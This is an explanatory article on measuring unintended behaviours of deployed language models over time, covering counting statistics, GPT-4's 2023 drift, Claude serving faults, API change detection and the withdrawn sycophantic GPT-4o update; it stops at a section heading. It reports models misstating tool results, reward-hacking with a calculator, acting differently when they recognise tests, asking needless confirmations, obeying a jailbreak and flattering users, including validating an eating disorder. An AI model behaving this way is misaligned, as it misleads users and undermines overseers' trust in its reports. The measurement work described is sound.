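# Tracking unintended behaviours of deployed AI models over time

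## What is recorded, and how a behaviour is counted

Tracking the unintended behaviours of AI models means finding things that a model in public use keeps doing against its developer's wishes, counting how often they happen, and comparing the counts as the model changes. Most of this work concerns large language models, which power coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model on very large amounts of text, then on tasks and feedback, and replaces it with a new version after some months. The new version is usually more capable and usually has different faults.

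*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured twenty kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. From the first model to the second, Lying About Tools, in which the model misstates what a tool such as web search returned or invents a result, rose from 65.0 to 206.8 cases per 100,000 assistant turns (responses by the model). Confirmation Hacking, in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6. A single safety score would have hidden at least one of these changes.

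### What counts as unintended

An unintended behaviour is something a model does repeatedly that its developer did not aim for and would remove or reduce if it could. This excludes ordinary mistakes caused by lack of ability, such as getting a long multiplication wrong. Williams and colleagues keep such mistakes out of their category Fabricated Facts by looking at the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. They count a false statement only if that reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. The category therefore works only while models' reasoning is legible.

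Someone who asks a chatbot for help with fraud is deliberately misusing it, and no change to the model will stop people from asking. But if the developer trained the model to refuse and it helps anyway, developers count that help as an unintended behaviour.

Disputed design choices are harder to separate from unintended behaviours. Some people find requests for confirmation irritating, while others want one before an assistant deletes a file. If a developer chose to have the model ask, a complaint about it is a disagreement with the developer's decision. The definition of Confirmation Hacking therefore depends on the word "needless", which two reasonable people could apply differently.

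Counting therefore needs a behaviour category, a written definition of one kind of behaviour that is precise enough to count responses by. A grader, which can be a person but is usually an AI model with fixed instructions, applies the definition. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and had it label only the last assistant turn of each conversation. The grader's labels are used to calculate prevalence, the share of responses, conversations or runs that show the behaviour.

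Some behaviours have names that point to their origin. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI classes calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, as reward hacking. In calculator hacking, the model does sums with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had run a search. The grader needs only this description of what the model does, because whether training caused the behaviour is a separate investigation.

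### The model and what surrounds it

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights. Users interact with a deployment, which consists of a model version, its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), its tools, its settings, the software that serves it, and the other people using it. A change in any of these can change what the grader finds.

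The sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, can change a model's score without any change to its weights. In an imaginary true/false test in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), lowering the temperature to zero raises the model's expected score from two thirds to three quarters. Serving software can have a larger effect. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an account of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, describes a pre-release check that caught a configuration without its tool-call parser, the component that turns the model's text into an actual request to a tool. To a customer, an agent without this parser would look like a worse model.

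Williams and colleagues forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave after release by having it answer earlier real conversations in a copy of the ChatGPT environment, a method called deployment simulation. They forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the rate in live use was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the copy and the real environment, and they suspect the sampling software in particular.

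Deployments also change while the model version stays the same, because users bring different work in different seasons and developers edit system prompts. In ChatGPT traffic, the median category varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring releases, but the categories that moved most varied more between releases. Drift is any change over time in how a service behaves, whether or not its name changes. A difference between two versions' rates is evidence of drift, but it is evidence about the weights only after someone has ruled out other causes.

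### The fields of a usable record

Public documentation rarely has enough detail to rule out possible explanations for a behaviour. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that Microsoft described a 2022 update of its image-recognition service only as "general performance and AI quality improvements". Reports sent to developers also lack detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting faults in AI products. Developers said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, the version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most of the forms ask for the model's name, but the other details can at best be entered in a free-text box.

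A usable record includes the model version, the dates of the responses and the configuration. It also gives the context, because an average can hide changes in opposite directions. When OpenAI updated a GPT-3 model in 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that answers improved on 21.2% of test questions and got worse on 14%. The record quotes the behaviour definition in full and names the grader's version. OpenAI had to recompute some of GPT-5's published test results after changing its graders, because the old figures were no longer comparable with the new ones. Severity needs its own field because a rare behaviour can do more damage than a common one. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted harm to one person recorded separately from harm to society. The record also includes the number of responses examined, which is needed to calculate a rate, and how the case was discovered.

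The record below is invented, as are the model "Larch" and its figures.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Model version | Larch 3.2, snapshot of 4 May 2026 |
| Dates of responses | 11 to 17 May 2026 |
| Configuration | Consumer chat app; system prompt revision 41; file storage and web search on; temperature 1.0; serving release 7.8 |
| Context | Document editing, mostly in conversations of more than ten turns |
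| Behaviour definition | "False save": the response claims to have saved a file, and the log for that turn holds no successful save |
| Grader | Larch 3.0 with grader instructions, revision 5 |
| Severity | Moderate for the individual (lost work); none known for society |
| Responses examined | 100,000, a random sample from 64,000 users |
| Cases | 20 |
| How found | Staff report on 8 May; count on production traffic afterwards |

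In the final entry, the staff member's report established that false saves happen, but only the random sample can show how often.

### Where the evidence comes from

Fixed tests put the same prompts to every model version, which makes versions easy to compare. However, somebody has to think of a behaviour before writing prompts for it, and prompts chosen because they provoke failure do not directly estimate how often failure happens in ordinary use. Models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are probably in a test, and may then act differently. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked which came from tests, it correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional test suites and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations. Unprompted remarks in the chain of thought about being in an alignment test were rarer, appearing in 1.2%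 to 26.8% of responses in two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles, avoids most of this. But it is private, so in practice only developers can count behaviours in it, and even they see only part of it. Williams and colleagues analysed roughly 1.3 million conversations, but excluded those from business customers and from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, as well as every conversation with a file attached. They would therefore have missed a behaviour that shows up mainly in attached spreadsheets.

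User and staff reports reveal behaviours that no test or grader was designed to detect. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were general service faults, so the figure applies only loosely to model behaviour. The number of reports doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs, because ten complaints may come from ten bad responses or from ten thousand, and a news story can multiply complaints overnight with no change in the model. Voluntary reports of drug side effects from doctors and patients have the same problem, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from them.

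Public incident reports, in databases and in filings to regulators, cover events outside the laboratory and are open to anyone. They count events that caused harm or nearly did, but Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether near misses should be included, or on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. This makes totals from two databases hard to compare.

### When the count is zero

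Suppose that a grader examines N responses and finds no case. If the true rate is p and the responses are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^N. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with it is the one at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/N for small p.

If a developer finds no cases in 100,000 responses, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 100,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 responses without a case. This rule, which divides 3 by the number of responses, is an old one in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death, for use with samples larger than 30.

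The 3/N bound accounts only for sampling error. When a study finds no cases, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly it searched as well as how many patients it covered, and both questions also apply to AI models. A grader that misses half of all cases doubles the bound to 6/N, and its false positives also distort the count when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Estimating rarer behaviours requires extrapolating beyond the sample, for instance from the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a model's sampled answer to a given query shows the behaviour.

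### Comparing two small counts

Suppose the previous version, Larch 3.1, produced 10 false saves in 100,000 responses, and Larch 3.2 produced the 20 in the record. The observed rate has doubled, but it is unclear whether the underlying rate has changed.

The standard error of a count of rare, independent events, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is the square root of the count. When two such counts are compared, their variances add, so the difference of 10 between counts of 10 and 20 has a standard error of √(10 + 20), or about 5.5. The difference is therefore 1.83 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. *Comparisons of 2 Intensities* (Hanley, 2012), a set of course notes for epidemiologists, also describes an exact test. If both model versions are equally prone to false saves, each of the 30 cases is equally likely to come from either version, and a split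 at least as uneven as 10 to 20 occurs about one time in ten. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.94 to 4.3, so the data are consistent with both no change and a quadrupling.

More data would settle the question. By Hanley's table, a study needs about 24 expected cases in the version with the lower rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If that rate is 10 per 100,000, the study needs roughly 235,000 responses from each version. Detecting a 40% increase would take nearly 1.2 million from each. Official statisticians are wary of small counts for the same reason. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality* (Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) explains that the US National Center for Health Statistics for decades printed an asterisk in place of any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths.

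From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rise in Lying About Tools and the fall in Confirmation Hacking were both clearly larger than sampling error. Even if each rate were based on only 100,000 independent responses, the rise would be more than eight standard errors and the fall about three and a half. In the same data, unsafe assistance with self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000. On the same assumption, that difference is less than half a standard error and is no evidence of improvement.

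This arithmetic assumes that responses are independent, but repeated turns by one user are not. A user whose file will not save tries again in the same conversation, with the same cause still in place. If the 20 false saves came from five users with four each, the sample is closer to five independent events than twenty, and the standard error of the count is √(5 × 4²), about 8.9, rather than the 4.5 given by the simple formula. Test questions that share a source are not independent either. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for questions about the same passage. Repeated answers to one prompt need the same care. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Analysts can draw one response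 per user, or group the cases by user and compute the error from the groups.

Tracking many categories also raises the risk of false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a comparison of two identical models across twenty independent categories will flag one false change on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%. Splitting the results by language or week adds comparisons and raises the risk further. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. For twenty categories, this raises the change needed for a flag from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.0.

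Williams and colleagues applied the same division to behaviours that nobody had yet defined. They allowed for up to ten unknown types in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations and assumed that their audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that a type would almost certainly appear that often if its rate were at least 2.86 per 100,000 conversations, which gives about 20 expected cases in the sample. Their audit found no new type, so on those assumptions none existed above that rate. The result depends mostly on the assumption about the audit's sensitivity, and the evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, in a retrospective trial.

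## Changes under an unchanged product name, in GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it but published little about what had changed. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, thought that people were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, and that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Complaints alone were not enough to establish whether the model had changed or users had become more observant.

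Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to older and newer versions of the same models. OpenAI offered dated snapshots of GPT-4, and of the less capable GPT-3.5, from March and June 2023. The researchers queried all four through OpenAI's programming interface (API), with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1. The third version of their paper, from October 2023, covers eight tasks.

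| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number (accuracy) | 1,000 | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (accuracy) | 500 | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (share answered directly) | 100 | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (share answered) | 1,506 | 97.6% to 22.1% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
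| Questions for an agent that searches Wikipedia (exact match) | 7,405 | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
| Easy programming problems (code accepted unedited) | 50 | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (accuracy) | 340 | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (exact match) | 467 | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed in opposite directions on most tasks. OpenAI probably wanted some of GPT-4's changes. When the researchers put the sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of them directly in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100% to 96%.

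Both snapshots were given the same questions, so their responses can be compared one by one, which is more informative than comparing totals. GPT-4's behaviour changed on 16 of the 100 sensitive questions, and its response rate fell by exactly 16 points, so every change was from answering to declining. If the snapshots were equally willing to answer, sixteen changes would all go in the same direction about once in 33,000 trials. GPT-3.5 changed on six questions, always from declining to answering. The equivalent probability is 1 in 32, which is unremarkable in a study with sixteen such comparisons. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, although its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

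Chen and colleagues also measured how much a single version's answers vary between runs. When they ran the opinion poll twice on each GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed. The repeat runs help readers judge how much of that 27% was chance.

### What the prime numbers measured

The first version of the paper, published in July 2023, tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* gives the headline result that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a test cannot show whether a model is checking anything if the correct answer is always "yes".

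Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper, happens regularly, and affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its capabilities. To test this explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor gave the four snapshots 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". They concluded that all four snapshots were guessing, and that GPT-4's default guess had changed.

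The table below shows how simple answering rules would score. The two GPT-4 rows use the counts of right and wrong answers that Chen and colleagues published after adding 500 composite numbers of their own.

| Source of the answers | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
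| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

Switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would lower a model's score from 100% to 0% on the primes-only test, but leave it at 50% on the balanced test. The June snapshot fits the "always composite" rule almost perfectly, but the March snapshot does not fit "always prime", since it recognised 70.4% of the composites.

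The two teams probably got different results for March because they chose different composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded those with a factor below 30, so the last digit would not show that a number was composite. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 84% on the first team's balanced set and would call all of the second team's composites prime. Both teams observed results close to these, but that does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

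The transcripts are ambiguous too. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March snapshot produced a list of every prime it needed to try, followed by a claim that none divided the number, with no division shown. Narayanan and Kapoor took this to mean the model was only pretending to test them. Chen and colleagues inspected eight such answers by hand, judged the logic mostly sound, and found the right conclusion in seven. They also give an example in which the model's answer included the false claim that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

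Neither side disputes that GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning on the prime-number task. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. This instruction raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but made almost no difference in June (51.0% without it, 51.1% with it). Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers.

Stronger evidence comes from the happy-number task, which Chen and colleagues added after the July version of their paper. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1² + 3² = 10, and 10 gives 1² + 0² = 1. Each question asked how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, so a default to "yes" or "no" could not affect the score. With the instruction to think step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2%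 in June. Without it, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. Almost all of the fall therefore came from the model no longer working through the problem. In June, it answered "one" about three quarters of the time, and a model that always answered "one" would have scored about 33%.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that a loss of ability was unproven. In an October 2023 summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. This is a plausible inference from how fine-tuning works, but their July article does not report a prompt that restored the June snapshot's reasoning. They acknowledged that for someone whose application relied on the old prompt, the practical effect was much the same as a loss of ability.

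### Formatting, and the authors' answer

The fall in working code has a simpler explanation, which is that by June GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code blocks, but they are not valid Python. Chen and colleagues sent each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study never checked whether the code itself was correct.

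In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and scored the code again. GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 48%. GPT-4's gain of nine problems out of 50 is about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. That is weak evidence that GPT-4 got better at programming, but good evidence that it did not get worse.

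The authors still counted the formatting as a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only and the extra marks would break any program that ran the answers automatically. Both readings are reasonable, so incorrect code and text added against instructions need separate behaviour categories. Formatting also explains some of the apparent progress. GPT-4 scored only 1.2% on the Wikipedia task in March partly because the agent software rejected correct answers that weren't in the required format.

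Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and built a new test that asked for a yes or no in square brackets on 200 research abstracts. By their count, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. However, the June snapshot did put its answer in brackets, and the researchers counted it as a failure because it wrote "Yes" with a capital letter. A slightly looser definition of compliance would have removed nearly the whole effect. A second result is stronger evidence of a decline. When told not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in answers to sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

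The paper does not show that OpenAI made the model worse on purpose to save money, which some users suspected. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the authors were not suggesting this.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

The 2023 study compared two versions that OpenAI had dated and labelled. In August 2025, users of Claude models began to report worse answers, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve the models, and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

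The first fault began on 5 August and affected Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary short requests to these servers, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

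The apparent size of this fault depends on whether one counts users or requests, and on the platform. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. An early public notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, gave the affected share only as "a small percentage" of requests.

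The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August, on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were affected until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in how the software chooses the next token. A model gives every candidate token a probability, and the software then picks at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so several chips rank the candidates together. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, which led to mismatched rankings, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 (the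 account gives both the 25th and the 26th), it removed the workaround and deployed new code meant to fix the cause.

The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the highest-ranked tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not publish what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

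### Why neither tests nor complaints isolated the faults

Before a change goes live, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check it, and tries it on a small group of users. None of this caught the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged response can still end in a correct answer.

Suppose a model normally scores 80% on 1,000 test questions, and 0.8% of requests go to a bad server where every answer fails. The score would fall by about 0.6 percentage points, which is less than its standard error of about 1.3 points. Even a perfectly run test of this size could not have detected the first fault in its early weeks. Tests on correctly configured servers would not have revealed it either. Anthropic responded by committing to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

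User reports led to the investigation, but Anthropic could not quickly identify a cause from them. In early August, it could not distinguish them from the usual complaints. After 29 August, many users had serious trouble while others saw none, and the symptoms differed between models and platforms because three faults were active at once. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the traffic change, but the company did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine.

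Anthropic's privacy rules also made the faults harder to reproduce. To protect users, the rules limit when staff may read users' conversations with Claude, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers lacked the examples they needed. Anthropic's announced remedies included tools for investigating user feedback without weakening these protections, and a test for unexpected characters in responses.

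Some of the same difficulties returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes another wave of complaints to three product changes that did not affect the API or the underlying serving systems. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Users had complained that long thinking made the program appear frozen. Others then complained that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The company came to regard the trade-off as wrong, but it had made it deliberately, so the change was more a design choice than an unintended behaviour in the strict sense.

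The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but an error made it delete the reasoning at every later turn too. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed it forgetting things and repeating itself. Two unrelated internal experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction to the system prompt to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. Engineers later removed system prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

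As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic again failed at first to reproduce the reported problems through internal use and evaluations. One of its new measures was to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer who suspects an unannounced change can only send requests and examine the responses. An old answer and a new one can differ even if the model has not changed, because sampling is random and the other requests a server is handling can slightly alter the model's calculations. Statistical methods therefore compare two collections of answers to test whether both could have come from the same source.

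Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*, and later work uses it as a baseline. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted reference, such as the same service at an earlier date. The test measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the sources probably differ. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap as large as the real one, the tester concludes that something has changed.

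With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model across several kinds of alteration, including watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. On two benchmarks, one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of the official service. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

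Repeating such a test every hour is expensive, because it requires thousands of tokens each time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. Some services will return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the token they chose. These numbers reveal small shifts that would rarely alter the chosen token. The researchers sent a single letter, "x", and asked for one token in reply. For each candidate token *i* they averaged its log probability over the old samples, *a*ᵢ, and over the new ones, *b*ᵢ, and then took the mean absolute difference over all *n* candidates:

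S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Random regrouping again shows how large S can become by chance. The method could detect a change in a model after a single step of fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by searching for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the first token's probability relative to the second is

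p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a temperature of 0.01, increasing d from 0 to 0.03 raises p from 50% to 95%. At a temperature of 1, the same change raises p to less than 51%. At low temperature, then, a small change has a large effect when the leading tokens are nearly tied, but no visible effect when one leads by a wide margin. The researchers found at least one near-tie on up to 78% of the 131 services they searched.

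The cheapest form of the method sends five such prompts three times each. Three samples from one prompt are too few, because an unchanged model with a perfect tie will give the same token all three times a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over the five prompts, and in live monitoring they counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

The costs below are for a year of hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Accuracy is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1.

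| Method | Cost per year | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Repeated sampling of longer answers | $146 | 0.67 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.92 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Near-tied prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 |

The last row comes from a larger set of models and alterations, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Both studies focused on very small changes, which makes repeated sampling look weaker than it would if the model had been replaced with an entirely different one.

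Hourly checks at the usual 5% significance threshold would raise more than one false alarm a day on a service that never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead adds up evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. Each check uses 800 short requests. In trials on their own server, the monitor detected changes of model, serving software and numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Most of the authors work for the company that runs the monitor, and they ran few trials.

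Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. They are known to have asked four providers for an explanation. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. Providers sometimes confirm a suspected change. Leshin and colleagues flagged one at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

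That case also shows that an alarm can go off without any answer getting worse, since moving to new hardware can shift the probabilities. None of these methods can show a customer whether refusals, false claims or coding errors have become more common, but they can help someone decide when to run a more expensive behavioural test, such as the one Chen and colleagues used.

Claude's faults would also have been hard to detect with these methods. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were going to the wrong servers, a daily check of 15 requests would have reached one of those servers on about one day in nine, and a single odd answer would not have counted as a lasting change. The 2026 changes were in Claude Code and related products, so a monitor connected to the API could not have detected them.

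### Pinned versions and retired models

Developers partly address drift by offering pinned versions, which are dated snapshots that customers can keep using after a newer one appears. In the dispute over GPT-4, Narayanan and Kapoor could test the March model on composite numbers only because OpenAI was still serving it. They noted that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months at the time.

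Once a developer withdraws a snapshot, outsiders can reanalyse its saved answers but cannot test it on new prompts. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so outsiders can still check whether the composite numbers GPT-4 recognised in March mostly ended in an even digit or a 5. Testing whether a new prompt restores the June snapshot's reasoning would require access to that snapshot.

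Customers also cannot directly verify that the model behind a pinned name stays the same. Log-probability tests are fairly reassuring about OpenAI, since they detected no changes on 19 of its services, including a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024 that the researchers followed from June to December 2025. Testers can keep a permanent reference copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But 34 of the 37 suspected changes were in services offering such models, so a tester's copy may not match what a provider serves under the same name.

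Sometimes a provider serves a different model under the old name. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI announced the change in its public changelog, and Chauvin and colleagues detected it independently. A customer who had not read the changelog could have kept running the same test under the old name and recorded the new model's answers as the old model's.

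## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The fault came from the model's training, unlike the faults that summer in Anthropic's servers. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it, and most of the results were good.

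Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user too much. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the episode, extends the term to agreement with views that are false, unethical or harmful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for almost any idea, and even support for delusions. The newsletter repeats a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

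OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

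Complaints exposed the flattery within days because OpenAI had given ChatGPT's users the same new version at nearly the same time, and because flattery is easy to recognise and describe. Anthropic would later need weeks to trace its server faults.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison called it "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, describes the training and testing in detail. Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage, but outsiders have no data to check it against.

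### How several small changes added up

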